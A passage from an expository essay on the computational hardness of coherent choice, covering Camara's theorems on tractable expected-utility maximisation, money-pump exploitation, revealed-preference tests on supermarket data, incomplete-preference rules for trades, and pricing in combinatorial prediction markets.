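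For other utility functions, a clause with two true parts may be worth more than a clause with one. If utility is the square of the total, for example, two winning tickets are worth four times as much as one. Camara corrects for this by splitting each clause's event into three equal pieces and adjusting the prizes in them. Each true clause then contributes 14/9, whether one or both of its parts are true, and each false clause contributes 6/9. In the general proof, Camara finds such a correction for every symmetric utility that isn't separable. In some cases the agent's best choice then reveals the assignment with the fewest true clauses instead of the most, but finding that assignment is also NP-hard.

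In a 2023 essay, *Tractable Choice*, Camara argues that this limit applies to people even if they aren't Turing machines. If someone could make these choices quickly by any means, we could use that person to solve NP-hard problems quickly, which would be very surprising.

Another objection is that the theorem concerns only worst cases. An agent might find the best choice within a minute on 99% of menus and settle for something worse on the rest. Camara answers that this may be reasonable but isn't maximising expected utility, since the axioms have to hold on every menu. Whether the agent can be exploited still depends on whether a trader can find the other 1% of menus.

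### When some choices depend on others

Symmetry is plausible for money from different assets but not for different goods. Camara gives an example without symmetry in which a person has to choose where to live, how much sunscreen to buy and whether to buy a winter coat. Having a coat doesn't change how much she values sunscreen in any given place. But if she can't get sunscreen, she may move somewhere colder and need the coat, so she can't decide on either purchase separately.

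She can still choose quickly. For each place, she picks the best sunscreen and the best coat separately, and then she compares the places. With ten places and twenty products that each come in ten varieties, she evaluates 2,000 pairs of a place and a variety and then compares ten plans, instead of comparing 10^21 complete combinations. Camara calls this kind of method dynamic choice bracketing.

To describe which utility functions allow this, Camara draws a network with a point for each choice. Two points are linked unless utility is the sum of a part that ignores one of the choices and a part that ignores the other. The place is linked to every product, but no two products are linked. The network's Hadwiger number is the largest number of points that can remain, all linked to each other, after we delete points or merge linked ones. The network for places and products can't be reduced to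 a triangle this way, so its Hadwiger number stays at 2 however many products we add. For the investor who cares about her total income and isn't risk-neutral, all the choices are linked to each other, so the Hadwiger number is n, the number of choices. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if its Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

Under Theorem 2, which does not assume symmetry, every coherent and tractable rule has a Hadwiger separable utility. The theorem relies on the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. According to this hypothesis, no algorithm solves satisfiability with three-part clauses in less than exponential time, even with polynomial-length advice prepared beforehand by someone who knows only the size of the problem. The weights of a trained system might play a role similar to this advice. The proof uses d mutually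 linked choices to encode a clause problem with d simple claims. If d grows faster than the logarithm of n, a time polynomial in n is less than exponential in d, so the agent would solve the clause problem faster than the hypothesis allows. When utility is symmetric, either none of the choices are linked or all of them are, which leads back to separable utility.

Theorem 3 is the converse and uses no hardness assumption. If an agent's utility is Hadwiger separable and easy to compute, then with suitable advice the agent can maximise expected utility on product menus in polynomial time.

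This converse seems too strong. Suppose the choices lie on a grid like the squares of a chessboard, and utility is the sum of x_i · x_j over all pairs of neighbouring squares. A network that can be drawn without crossing lines never reduces to more than four mutually linked points, so this utility is Hadwiger separable on a board of any size. But the lotteries can reserve a separate event for each pair of neighbours, and so reward any combination of the pair's choices. The agent's problem then includes the vertex cover problem, which is to choose the fewest points in a network so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. This problem is NP-hard even for networks drawn without crossing lines. An agent that worked across the board row by row would need a plan for every combination of choices in a row, and the rows get longer as the board grows.

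Camara's website lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*, so the statement may change. Theorem 2 and the remaining theorem don't depend on it.

### The trilemma

Theorem 4 is about an agent that has a goal it can't maximise in polynomial time. The agent could choose coherently by maximising a different, easier utility function, or it could use an approximation that does fairly well by its goal but doesn't maximise anything. Camara compares the two by the fraction of the best possible expected payoff that each guarantees on every product menu.

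For many goals, no coherent and tractable rule guarantees any fixed positive fraction once the number of menus is large, but there is a tractable rule that breaks the axioms and guarantees at least half. The agent can therefore have any two of tractability, coherence and a guaranteed fraction, but not all three. The theorem assumes that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms even with polynomial-length advice, which is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the assumption behind Theorem 2. The theorem covers goals that are symmetric and strictly increasing, have diminishing returns, and grow sufficiently slowly as n increases, such as the square root of total income, √(x_1 + … + x_n).

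To see why a coherent agent does so badly at this goal, suppose it faces 98 menus and someone will draw a number from 1 to 100. Each menu contains two tickets. The first wins £1 on a single number from 1 to 98, different for each menu. The second wins £1 on 99 or 100, whichever menu it comes from. An agent with a separable utility that prefers more money to less takes the second ticket every time, because a 2% chance is better than a 1% chance. It wins £98 with probability 0.02, so its expected payoff is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.2. The best choice is to spread the wins out by taking one ticket of the second kind and 97 of the first, which wins £1 with probability 0.99. The separable agent therefore gets a fifth of the best payoff. With 9,998 menus and 10,000 numbers, it would get a fiftieth.

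A Hadwiger separable utility can have some links between choices, but Camara shows that it always leaves a large group of choices with no links between them, and the same kind of menu works on that group.

The approximation that guarantees half is a greedy rule. The agent goes through the menus in order and takes whichever lottery adds most to its expected payoff given its earlier picks, as if it would get nothing from the later menus. On the first menu above, it takes the ticket with a 2% chance. On the second, another ticket that wins on 99 or 100 would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), about 0.008, while the ticket with its own number adds 0.01. The agent takes the ticket with its own number there and on every later menu, and ends up with the best possible payoff of 0.99.

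In general the greedy rule won't find the best choice, but it always gets at least half the best possible payoff. Each pick may lower the best payoff still within reach, but never by more than the pick itself adds, because the goal has diminishing returns. Over all the menus, the total shortfall is therefore at most the payoff the agent ends up with.

Camara also shows how to improve on any coherent and tractable rule, provided the goal is easy to compute. The agent works out what that rule and the greedy rule would each pick, then takes the option with the higher expected payoff by its goal. It never does worse than the coherent rule on a product menu, and it's guaranteed at least half the best payoff. Camara concludes that a bounded agent may serve its interests best by making choices that no utility function explains.

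### From broken axioms to a sure loss

The theorem shows that a bounded agent may have good reason to break the axioms, but not that anyone could exploit the agent for doing so. Ties aside, the greedy rule makes the same choices as an agent that ranks packages of lotteries by their first part, uses the second part only to break ties, and so on. Such a ranking violates continuity but satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. Since no money-pump argument supports continuity, an agent that used this ranking for everything would be tractable, safe from money pumps, and guaranteed at least half the best payoff on every product menu.

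It would also make some terrible choices elsewhere. Suppose it can have £0.50 from the first asset and nothing from 99 others, or £0.49 from the first and £1 from each of the others. It ranks the first package higher, even though by its goal that package is worth √0.5, or about 0.7, and the second is worth nearly 10. The guarantee of one half doesn't apply here, because it covers only product menus and this is a choice between two complete packages.

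A sensible agent would compare those two packages by its actual goal, which takes hardly any computation. But then it has the same problem as the agent with the knapsack. Suppose an agent compares pairs of packages by a symmetric goal that isn't separable, and chooses from product menus by a polynomial-time rule. If it always picked a package at least as good, by its own comparison, as every other on the menu, it would be maximising expected utility, which is NP-hard by Theorem 1. So if P ≠ NP, on some menus it picks a package and would then pay to swap it for another that it could have had for free.

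In this case hardness leads to exploitation, but the exploitation is fairly mild. The agent won't pay more for a swap than it is worth to the agent. A trader could charge nearly £18 to replace A with B and C, and the agent would still be slightly better off than with A. If the agent's rule guarantees half the best payoff, it still has at least half after paying. The trader can take more only by getting the agent to go back to the menu, and the agent can prevent that by comparing its new pick with what it already has. The trader also has to find the better package, which may be no easier for him than for the agent unless he designed the menu around a package he knew.

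Gustafsson's condition that the trader mustn't know more than the agent is awkward to apply here, because the trader has no extra information but has done more computation. The agent's ranking of packages is coherent, and the swap shows only that the agent didn't search well enough. One could say that the trader is charging for a useful calculation.

Camara's other approximations are also hard to classify. The rule that takes the better of two answers can choose X over Y from one menu and Y over X from another, which is the sort of inconsistency that made the knapsack agent vulnerable. Another rule is for the person who can eat only one fruit. It first solves an easier problem in which she may take fractions of tickets, then uses those fractions as probabilities for choosing whole tickets. This guarantees about 63% of the best expected payoff. Choosing at random between options that one doesn't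 value equally is inconsistent with maximising expected utility. But whether a trader can be certain of a profit depends on how the agent responds to later offers, which the rule doesn't specify.

The axioms don't prevent every sure loss of money. Suppose an investor brackets narrowly and values x pounds from any asset at √x. One of her assets pays £100 if a coin lands heads, and another pays £100 if the same coin lands tails. Together they pay £100 for certain. Taken alone, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, the same as a sure £25, so she will sell each for £26. She ends up with £52 instead of £100 however the coin lands.

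Her preferences satisfy all four axioms. By her own utility function she has gained, since 2 × √26 is about 10.2 and keeping the two assets was worth 10. She has lost only if she really wants more money in total, and Camara notes that the utility function behind narrow bracketing may not treat money from different sources as interchangeable. An investor who does care about the total, and isn't risk-neutral, can't avoid such losses by making coherent choices about the total, because that is intractable by Theorem 1.

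Real people lose money this way. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices between gambles at the same time, and many picked a combination that was plainly worse than another available one. In a shopping experiment in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), participants who bracketed narrowly earned $1.34 less on average than those who considered the decisions together. But people don't seem to bracket as consistently as Theorem 1 would require. In *Analyzing Individual Bracketing Behavior in Risk Aggregation Tasks*, De Giorgi, Omar and Post (2026) gave people pairs of independent gambles for real money. Only a minority always considered the gambles separately or always together. Most did something in between that varied a good deal from one decision to the next. The researchers interpret this as inconsistency rather than a rule for saving effort.

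### Hard signals and hard games

Choice can be intractable even when there are very few options. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers an agent with a small, fixed set of states, actions and utilities, who receives a signal about the true state. The agent has a complete description of the random process that produces the signal, but isn't given the signal's probability in each state. An investor who reads a company's accounts, knowing how the company prepares them, is in roughly this position.

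Liu proves that no polynomial-time method always finds the best action given the signal, unless one action is best in every state, so the agent can ignore the signal. The proof needs only two possible signals. It assumes that no polynomial-time method can decide whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula, which is weaker than assuming P ≠ NP.

Settling for a good action instead of the best one does little to reduce the computation needed. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 1 if it rains and 0.6 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home is worth 0.2 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. An agent that always takes the umbrella gets at least 60% of the best payoff after any signal. If P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee 61%.

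The agent might aim only to do well on average over the signals. If rain has a probability of one half, always taking the umbrella gives an average payoff of 0.8, while an agent that always knew the weather would get 1. Under a stronger assumption, which cryptographers also rely on, no polynomial-time method guarantees more than 80% of the best average payoff for every source of signals. But if there are few possible signals, the agent can simulate the source many times in each state, count how often each signal appears, and choose by those counts. With high probability, this achieves any fixed fraction below 100% of the best average payoff.

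An agent that always takes an umbrella does worse than it could, but nobody can use that to take its money. It is in more danger if it also bets. The hard cases in Liu's proof for guarantees after every signal include signals that can occur in only one state. If the agent has seen a signal that occurs only when it rains, and still sells $1 bets on rain for 50 cents, anyone who has worked out what the signal means can buy them and be certain to win. The lamp example in the previous section has the same difficulty.

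*Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) lowers the standard much further, in games with many players. In a pure Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to what the others do. The paper requires only that no player choose a worst response, an action strictly worse than all the player's other actions. When a short program computes the payoffs, deciding whether any combination of actions meets this standard is NP-complete, for any fixed number of two or more actions per player. In potential games, where such a combination always exists, finding one is as hard as finding a pure Nash equilibrium, for which no polynomial-time method is known. The lower standard does help in some games where each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. In those games, a randomised method can find a combination with no worst responses in polynomial time, although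 deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is still NP-complete.

These results aren't about exploitation, and a player who avoids a worst response may still be open to a money pump. A single player who knows what the others are doing can avoid the worst action by checking each one. Finding actions that suit all the players at once is hard, because changing one player's action can make another's the worst response. Camara's greedy agent has an easier task, because it can make up for a poor pick on one menu with good picks on others.

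Something similar is possible in games if a few players are allowed to do badly. Ahunbay and colleagues show that if each player has ten actions, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can find a combination of actions in which 90% of the players avoid their worst response. Finding one for any larger fixed share is NP-hard. If the players must play best responses instead, the largest tractable share is 10%.

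## Cases in which exploitation is easy to detect or avoid

In the hard problems so far, a short description usually stands for a very large number of options or worlds, but a list of somebody's purchases contains only the choices she made. Economists have long used such lists to test whether people choose consistently, and the basic test takes very little computation.

### Testing a shopping record

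Suppose apples cost £1 and pears cost £2, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears. The next week apples cost £2 and pears cost £1, and she buys two apples and one pear. She spends £5 each week, although the other basket would have cost £4. Her purchases suggest that she prefers each basket to the other.

An arbitrageur can buy each basket when it costs £4 and sell it to her for the £5 she paid, gaining £2 on her total spending of £10. She could have saved the same £2 by buying the two baskets in the opposite order.

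Let p and p′ be the prices in the two weeks, let x and x′ be the baskets she bought, and write p · x for the cost of x at prices p. The arbitrageur gains

p · (x − x′) + p′ · (x′ − x).

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) divides this gain by the shopper's total spending to get a money pump index, which is 20% here. For a cycle of more than two purchases, it adds up the differences in cost between each basket and the next one in the cycle.

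A shopper who buys one basket of goods reveals that she likes it at least as much as any other she could have bought for the same money or less. If the other basket was cheaper, she reveals that she strictly prefers the one she bought. Her record of purchases is inconsistent if a chain of these comparisons leads back to the basket it started from and at least one of them is strict. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a record is consistent exactly when it fits some continuous, concave utility function under which more is always better.

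To run the test, a program draws an arrow from each purchase to every other whose basket would have cost no more at the time, then looks for cycles. Hal Varian's 1982 method takes about n³ steps for n purchases. Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, reduces this to about n², or about a million steps for a thousand purchases. His method sorts the purchases into groups within which a path of arrows leads from every purchase to every other. The record is inconsistent exactly when an arrow inside a group represents a strict preference.

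If the shopper had bought the two baskets in the opposite order, she would have spent £4 each week when the other basket cost £5, and her record would have passed. Afriat's method also constructs a utility function for a consistent record. One function that fits this record is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, where a is the number of apples and b is the number of pears. A basket costs a + 2b pounds at the first week's prices, so nothing she could buy for £4 that week has a utility above 4. The two apples and one pear she would have bought have a utility of exactly 4.

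A linear program can find the best basket for this utility function if the goods can be bought in any quantity, including fractions. The same is true for any consistent record of purchases, because Afriat's function is always the smallest of several weighted sums, one for each purchase. A finite record therefore can't show that a shopper is solving the kind of problem Camara proved hard, as the result of Echenique, Golovin and Wierman implies.

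An arbitrageur can still profit from a shopper who passes the test. Suppose she buys ten apples at £2 each in a week when she is well off, and one apple at £1 the next week, when she isn't. Her choices reveal only that she prefers ten apples to one, so she passes. But the formula gives 18 − 9 = £9, which is what she would have saved by buying one apple in the first week and ten in the second. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of the money pump that correspond to two notions of utility maximisation. The formula never gives a positive number for a shopper who maximises the value of her basket minus its cost, if a pound is worth the same to her every week. Each week, the value minus cost of the basket she buys is at least as high as that of the other basket. Adding these inequalities cancels the values and leaves only the costs.

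### Households in a supermarket

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to checkout data on the food purchases of 494 households in a Midwestern American city from 1991 to 1993. They grouped each household's purchases into 26 four-week periods. The records of 396 households were inconsistent, but the index was typically only about 6%, or about $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213.

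Comparing pairs of purchases was enough to find an inconsistency for 395 of these households. Inconsistencies that pairwise comparison misses were very rare among these shoppers, although they can occur in betting, where the prices of bets on A, B, and "A and B" can be incoherent together even though every pair is coherent.

Some of the inconsistencies may not be real. The study used shelf prices, but about 14% of transactions took place at other prices, mainly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues found that price errors as large as the typical coupon discount could explain every cycle they observed. When they assumed errors a fifth of that size, about 5% of the cycles were too large to explain. But their test is deliberately lenient, and it assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period. They describe the arbitrageur as a fictional character and take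 no position on whether anyone could really extract money from these households.

In simulations where households divided the same budgets among foods at random, an average of only three or four of the 494 households had inconsistent records. Random shoppers in these data did far better on the test than real ones, so a consistent record is poor evidence that a shopper has thought about her purchases.

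### The worst cycle and the average one

Twenty-six purchases can form about 4.4 × 10^25 different cycles. Testing for consistency doesn't require listing them, but computing the average index over all the inconsistent ones apparently does. Echenique and colleagues therefore looked only at cycles of up to four purchases, of which each household has 95,225.

In a 2013 comment under the same title, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that calculating the mean or median index is computationally hard. Smeulders, who co-wrote the comment, sets out the proof in his thesis. It relies on the problem of counting the cycles in a network, for which a polynomial method would give one for every problem in NP. Given any network, one can construct a shopping record whose inconsistencies match the network's cycles, then add two purchases that form one more cycle with a known index. If altering those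 two purchases raises that cycle's index by 0.01 and the mean index by 0.0001, there must be 100 cycles in all, so the original network has 99.

An exploiter wants the cycle that yields the most for each pound the shopper spends, rather than the average over all cycles, and he can find it in about n³ log n steps. To learn whether any cycle yields more than 10%, he gives each arrow a score equal to the gain on that step minus 10% of what the shopper spent there. He then looks for a cycle whose scores have a positive total, using standard shortest-path methods, which are fast. By repeating this with other percentages, he can home in on the highest yield. Smeulders processed the whole supermarket data set in a few seconds. Among households with inconsistent records, the index averaged 9.4% for the worst cycle and 3.4% for the mildest.

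Another measure of inconsistency is the smallest number of purchases one would have to ignore to make the rest consistent. For the shopper with the apples and pears, that number is one. Computing it is NP-hard in general, and Smeulders proves that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a consistent set of purchases that is at least some fixed fraction of the size of the largest one.

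The same contrast appears in a result on surveys. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (He and Hu, 2026) studies respondents who answer the same m questions in n rounds, each time under a different constraint that forces them to trade some answers off against others. A respondent has an ideal set of answers, called a peak, so unlike the shopper she doesn't always want more. Testing her answers for consistency requires deciding which side of each round's constraint the peak lies on. There are 2^n possible patterns of sides, but He and Hu prove that at most 2(m + 1)n of them matter. With ten questions and thirty rounds, that is 660 patterns instead of about a billion, and each needs only the ordinary cycle test. Finding the largest number of rounds that fit a single peak is still NP-hard.

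Testing can also become hard if the utility function must have a particular structure. If utility must be a sum of one part for food and another for everything else, linear programming can test a record in polynomial time. The test becomes NP-hard if food only has to contribute through a single score, which can combine with other goods in any way. The supermarket study relies on this weaker kind of separability, since it analyses households' food purchases without looking at their other purchases.

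### What a clean record leaves open

More than one utility function fits the consistent shopper's two purchases. Afriat's method gives one, and another is a × b, the number of apples times the number of pears. The two functions predict different choices later. If apples cost £1, pears cost £4 and she has £8, she would buy eight apples under the first function, but four apples and a pear under the second.

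Her next purchase might not fit any utility function. Suppose apples and pears both cost £1 in the third week, and she spends £3 on three apples when two apples and a pear would have cost the same. But in the first week she paid £4 for two apples and a pear when three apples would have cost £3. Her record now contains a cycle, and an arbitrageur could make £1 from it.

Checking a rule for making choices can be much harder than checking a list of choices. Suppose a program ranks bundles of a hundred items by their binary numbers, as in the first section, with one exception. If the first 97 items, read as a list of true and false values, satisfy a given formula, the program prefers adding only item 100 over adding only item 98. It still prefers item 98 to item 99 and item 99 to item 100, so its preferences contain a cycle that a trader can exploit exactly when some assignment satisfies the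 formula. The program is short, but deciding whether rules like this one contain a cycle is NP-hard, and an auditor could check a million of its choices without finding anything wrong.

Even when a record contains a cycle, it can be hard to tell what produced it. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) discusses someone who picks x over y, y over z, z over x, and x when all three are available. She might rank x above y and y above z, but overlook x when the only other option is z. Or she might rule out z whenever y is available, then choose by a second ranking with z first, x second and y last. A trader could pump her in either case, but reminding her that x was available would stop the pump only in the first case.

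These four choices alone have twelve explanations of the second kind. With four options, a program that tried every pair of criteria would have to check more than seven million pairs. Akgün and Gerasimou instead used logical inference to rule out many candidates at once, which let them analyse experiments with four and five options in a few hours on a laptop.

### Refusing trades

An agent that refuses every trade can't lose to a money pump, and refusing requires no computation. But the agent also gives up every gain from trading. In the knapsack example from the previous section, it would be stuck with A even if a trader offered it B and C.

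Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defines two standards. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. An agent that refuses every offer is unexploitable but not opportunistic. Like a forecaster who is certain of one arbitrary world, it avoids sure losses but isn't useful.

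In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that gives up much less, for agents whose preferences have gaps. Let A be a violin, A-plus the same violin with £10 in its case, and B an album of family photographs. The agent prefers A-plus to A but has no preference between B and either of them. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer A-plus to B.

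Like the agent with the apple and the orange in the first section, this agent could swap A-plus for B and then B for A, and end up £10 worse off. Under Thornley's rule, the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it takes B, it has turned down A-plus, so it must then refuse A, which is worse than A-plus. It has no preference between A and B, so refusing A doesn't go against its preferences, and it keeps the album.

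Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can work out how it will respond to them. If the rule did make the agent act against a preference, the agent would face a choice between Y and Z and prefer Y, but the rule would forbid Y because it is worse than some X that the agent had turned down. The agent would have to take Z, which is worse than Y and therefore worse than X. Everything the agent could get by turning down X would then be worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

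The rule can fail if the agent doesn't know what will happen later. Suppose the agent swaps A-plus for B, a fire destroys B, and someone then offers the agent A for free. The rule forbids the agent to accept A, because A is worse than A-plus. Read literally, the rule also forbids the agent to refuse, because having nothing is even worse.

The assumption of transitivity matters too, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow Thornley's rule without acting against them, but an agent with cyclic preferences cannot. Bales gives the example of a company board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board decides by majority vote, so its preferences are cyclic. If it gives up Y for X, Thornley's rule stops it from moving on to Z, because it prefers Y to Z and has already turned Y down. This prevents the money pump but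 overrules the majority that prefers Z to X.

Many companies run by boards like this one do well, which Bales takes as a sign that being exploitable often does little harm. To pump the board, a trader would have to know its members' preferences and be able to supply X, Y and Z. A trader willing to go to that trouble could instead exploit the board by feeding it false information or by understanding the market better, and no rule about refusing trades would prevent that.

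### Whether the gaps survive

Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has made no trades may choose either A or B. Once it has turned down A-plus for B, it will never swap B for A, just like an agent that prefers B to A.

Under Petersen's related rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent chooses among whole plans. An agent that holds A-plus can plan to keep it, to swap it for B and stop, or to swap it for B and then B for A. It prefers the first plan to the last, so it rejects the last and may follow either of the others.

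A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this approach "just frontloads all the trammelling". Trammelling is the process by which an agent's earlier choices limit its later ones until it acts as if it had complete preferences. The reader argues that if the agent settles on a plan at the start, the gaps in its preferences disappear at once instead of gradually. This matters to researchers who want an AI system to have no preference between being shut down and continuing to run, so that it won't use resources to bring about either.

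The objection is correct for any single series of trades. Whatever the agent ends up with, some complete ranking puts that option first, just as several utility functions fit a short record of purchases. The objection fails when we compare different series. The agent may take A when it is offered only A and B, but keep B over A if it has already turned down A-plus. An agent that preferred one of the two would make the same choice both times, and an agent that was indifferent between them would never have given up A-plus for B. A complete ranking could still fit these choices if we treated "A after turning down A-plus" as a different outcome from A. But Bales notes that with enough freedom in assigning probabilities and utilities, one can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility.

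Preference gaps can lead an agent to choose a worse gamble even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In an example from *Why Not Subagents?*, an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If a coin lands heads, the agent gets mushroom and may swap it for anchovy. If it lands tails, the agent gets anchovy and may swap it for pepperoni. Because it has no preference about either swap, it might decline both, which gives it an even chance of mushroom or anchovy. Accepting both would give it an even chance of pepperoni or anchovy, which it prefers by the independence axiom.

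Remembering rejected options doesn't help here, because the agent receives only one of the two offers. It has to compare its plans before the toss. Comparing plans doesn't force it to complete its preferences. It must avoid planning to decline both swaps, but one way to do that is to plan to accept only on heads, which gives it anchovy for certain.

### Memory and compact menus

When offers come one at a time, an agent can follow Thornley's rule with little computation. It keeps a list of the options it has turned down and compares each new option with those on the list. It can delete any option that is worse than another on the list, because anything worse than the deleted option is also worse than the one that remains. An agent with complete preferences would only have to remember the best option it had rejected. If it has many preferential gaps, the list could grow with every offer, but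 after a thousand simple swaps the agent would need at most a thousand comparisons to check the next offer.

An agent with very little memory could remember only what it started with and refuse anything worse. This protects the agent that starts with A-plus. But suppose it starts with a cheaper violin, and someone lets it swap that for A-plus, then A-plus for B, and then B for A. It accepts A because A is better than the cheaper violin, and so loses £10 it could have kept. Its losses are limited, though, because it never ends up with anything worse than it started with.

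Compact descriptions make looking ahead and remembering computationally harder. If each of thirty offers would replace whatever the agent holds, there are at most 31 things it could end up holding, but if each would add a different item to a collection, there are about a billion collections it could end up with.

The knapsack agent has the same problem when it packs A, because it turns down every other bundle that would fit. With a hundred items, it couldn't list all of those. To follow Thornley's rule exactly, it would have to make sure that no bundle it had turned down was worth more than the one it was about to accept, which means solving the packing problem that its shortcut was meant to avoid.

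An agent could remember only the bundles it has held, which is enough to stop a trader from selling it the same improvement twice.

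## Prediction markets on combinations of events

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Some markets only match buyers with sellers. Others have an automated market maker, a program that will buy or sell any contract on its list at any time. If the list includes contracts on related events, inconsistent prices give traders a sure profit, which economists call arbitrage. The program can't prevent this by refusing trades, because its purpose is to accept them.

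### Hanson's pricing rule

The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known pricing rule, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Let n be the number of possible outcomes, and let q_ω be the number of contracts on outcome ω that the program has sold so far. The rule uses a cost function

C(q) = b · ln Σ e^(q_ω / b),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. A trader whose purchase changes the totals from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The current price of outcome ω is e^(q_ω / b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes. The liquidity parameter b determines how slowly prices move.

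Suppose b is $100 and a game has two possible winners. Both prices start at $0.50. A trader who buys 50 contracts on the home team pays about $28.09, and the price rises to $0.62. The prices of the outcomes always add up to 1, and the price of a combined event is the sum of the prices of its outcomes, so the prices are coherent. A trader who buys contracts and immediately sells them back recovers exactly what he paid, so he can't take money from the program by repeating these trades.

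The program can still lose money, but at most b · ln n, which is the value of C before anyone trades. If outcome ω happens, the program owes q_ω dollars and has taken in C(q) − b · ln n. The limit follows because C(q) is never less than q_ω. The loss comes close to this limit only if traders push the price of the correct outcome close to 1, so the operator is in effect paying them for information. A program that never changed its prices could also be coherent, but its losses would have no limit, because anyone who knew the result could keep buying the winning contract.

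A knockout tournament with 64 teams has 63 games, since each game eliminates one team, and 2^63 possible outcomes. The operator's maximum loss is b · ln 2^63, or about 44 times b. Separate markets on the 63 games would have the same total maximum loss, since each could lose b · ln 2. The operator can therefore offer bets on every combination of results without risking more money than in separate markets on the games.

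### Counting outcomes

Computing the prices by adding up the terms of the cost function for the tournament would take about 292 years at a billion outcomes a second. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) prove in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that computing these prices is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, and so at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists. The result holds even if traders can bet only that at least one of two events will happen, or can bet only that both will.

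The proof uses a list of k clauses about N events, with two parts in each clause. A trader buys b · ln 2^N contracts on each clause. In the cost function, each purchase multiplies an outcome's term by 2^N if the clause is true in that outcome. An outcome that makes every clause true contributes 2^(kN), and any other contributes at most 2^((k−1)N). If at least one outcome makes every clause true, there are fewer than 2^N others, which together contribute less than 2^(kN). Dividing the total by 2^(kN) and rounding down then gives the number of outcomes that make every clause true. One can work out the total from a series of prices, so a fast way to compute prices would be a fast way to count these outcomes. Counting them is #P-hard, even though it is easy to tell whether two-part clauses can all be true together.

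Chen and colleagues prove the same for bets on a horse race, such as "horse A finishes third" or "horse A beats horse B". For bets on finishing positions, they also give a workaround. The program keeps a table with a row for each horse and a column for each position, in which every row and column adds up to 1. Any such table is a weighted average of possible finishing orders, so its prices are coherent. After a purchase, the program raises the prices of what the trader bought, then rescales the rows and columns until they add up to 1 again, to whatever precision it needs. This takes polynomial time and bounds the operator's loss. A market maker that responds to trades can therefore avoid exploitation on these bets, up to a small rounding error, without computing Hanson's exact prices, which are intractable.

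*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a class of other pricing rules, so changing the formula doesn't always help. Restricting the bets can make pricing easier. Yiling Chen, Sharad Goel and David Pennock found a polynomial-time method for tournaments in which people bet only on how far each team will get. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues write in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) that this method can't price a comparison such as "Duke wins more games than Cornell".

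Yahoo! let people bet on comparisons in Predictalot, a play-money market on the 2010 American college basketball tournament, and estimated the prices by random simulation. The estimates became volatile as the tournament went on. To prevent easy arbitrage, the program drew a fresh sample when it carried out a trade, so some people paid a price quite different from the one quoted.

### Checking a few claims at a time

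An operator could instead run a separate small market for each claim and check small groups of them for inconsistencies, an approach called local coherence. For a fixed group size k, this check takes polynomial time (Dragonevskiy, 2026, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*), whereas checking all the claims together is NP-complete. The work still grows quickly with k. A thousand claims form about 250 times as many groups of four as groups of three.

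Suppose a market prices three claims, A, B and C, at $0.50 each. It also charges $1 for each of the bets "A and B differ", "B and C differ" and "A and C differ", which pay $1 if exactly one of the two claims is true. The prices of A, B and "A and B differ" are consistent with each other, because A might be true and B false half the time, and the reverse the other half. The same holds for the other two pairs. But among three claims that are each true or false, at least two must match, so at most two of the three bets can pay. An exploiter who sells the market all three bets takes in $3 and pays out at most $2, which guarantees a profit of at least $1, or 1/3 per unit stake.

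Checking A, B and C together would catch this, but no fixed group size catches every inconsistency. Suppose a large network has a claim at every point, and for each link the market charges $1 for a bet that pays $1 if the claims at its two ends differ. If the network has no loops of k links or fewer, any k claims can alternate between true and false along the links among them, so every check of k claims passes. But in some very large random networks, after we remove their few short loops, no way of settling the claims makes much more than half of the bets pay. An exploiter who sold the market every bet would then keep nearly half the total stake. As with Håstad's clauses, he could do this without analysing the network first.

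### Removing arbitrage from a basketball market

In 2012 Miroslav Dudík, Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock proposed a market maker that checks a list of inequalities between prices instead of every small group. Kroer and colleagues, who build on the method, give an example that compares two teams. If Duke wins at most three games, then either Cornell wins more games than Duke or Cornell also wins at most three. So the price of "Duke wins at most three games" should be no higher than the combined price of "Cornell wins more games than Duke" and "Cornell wins at most three games". If the first costs $0.70 and the others cost $0.20 and $0.40, a trader could sell the first, buy the others, and be sure to make at least $0.10. The market maker makes that trade itself and keeps adjusting prices until the inequality holds, so the operator keeps the profit.

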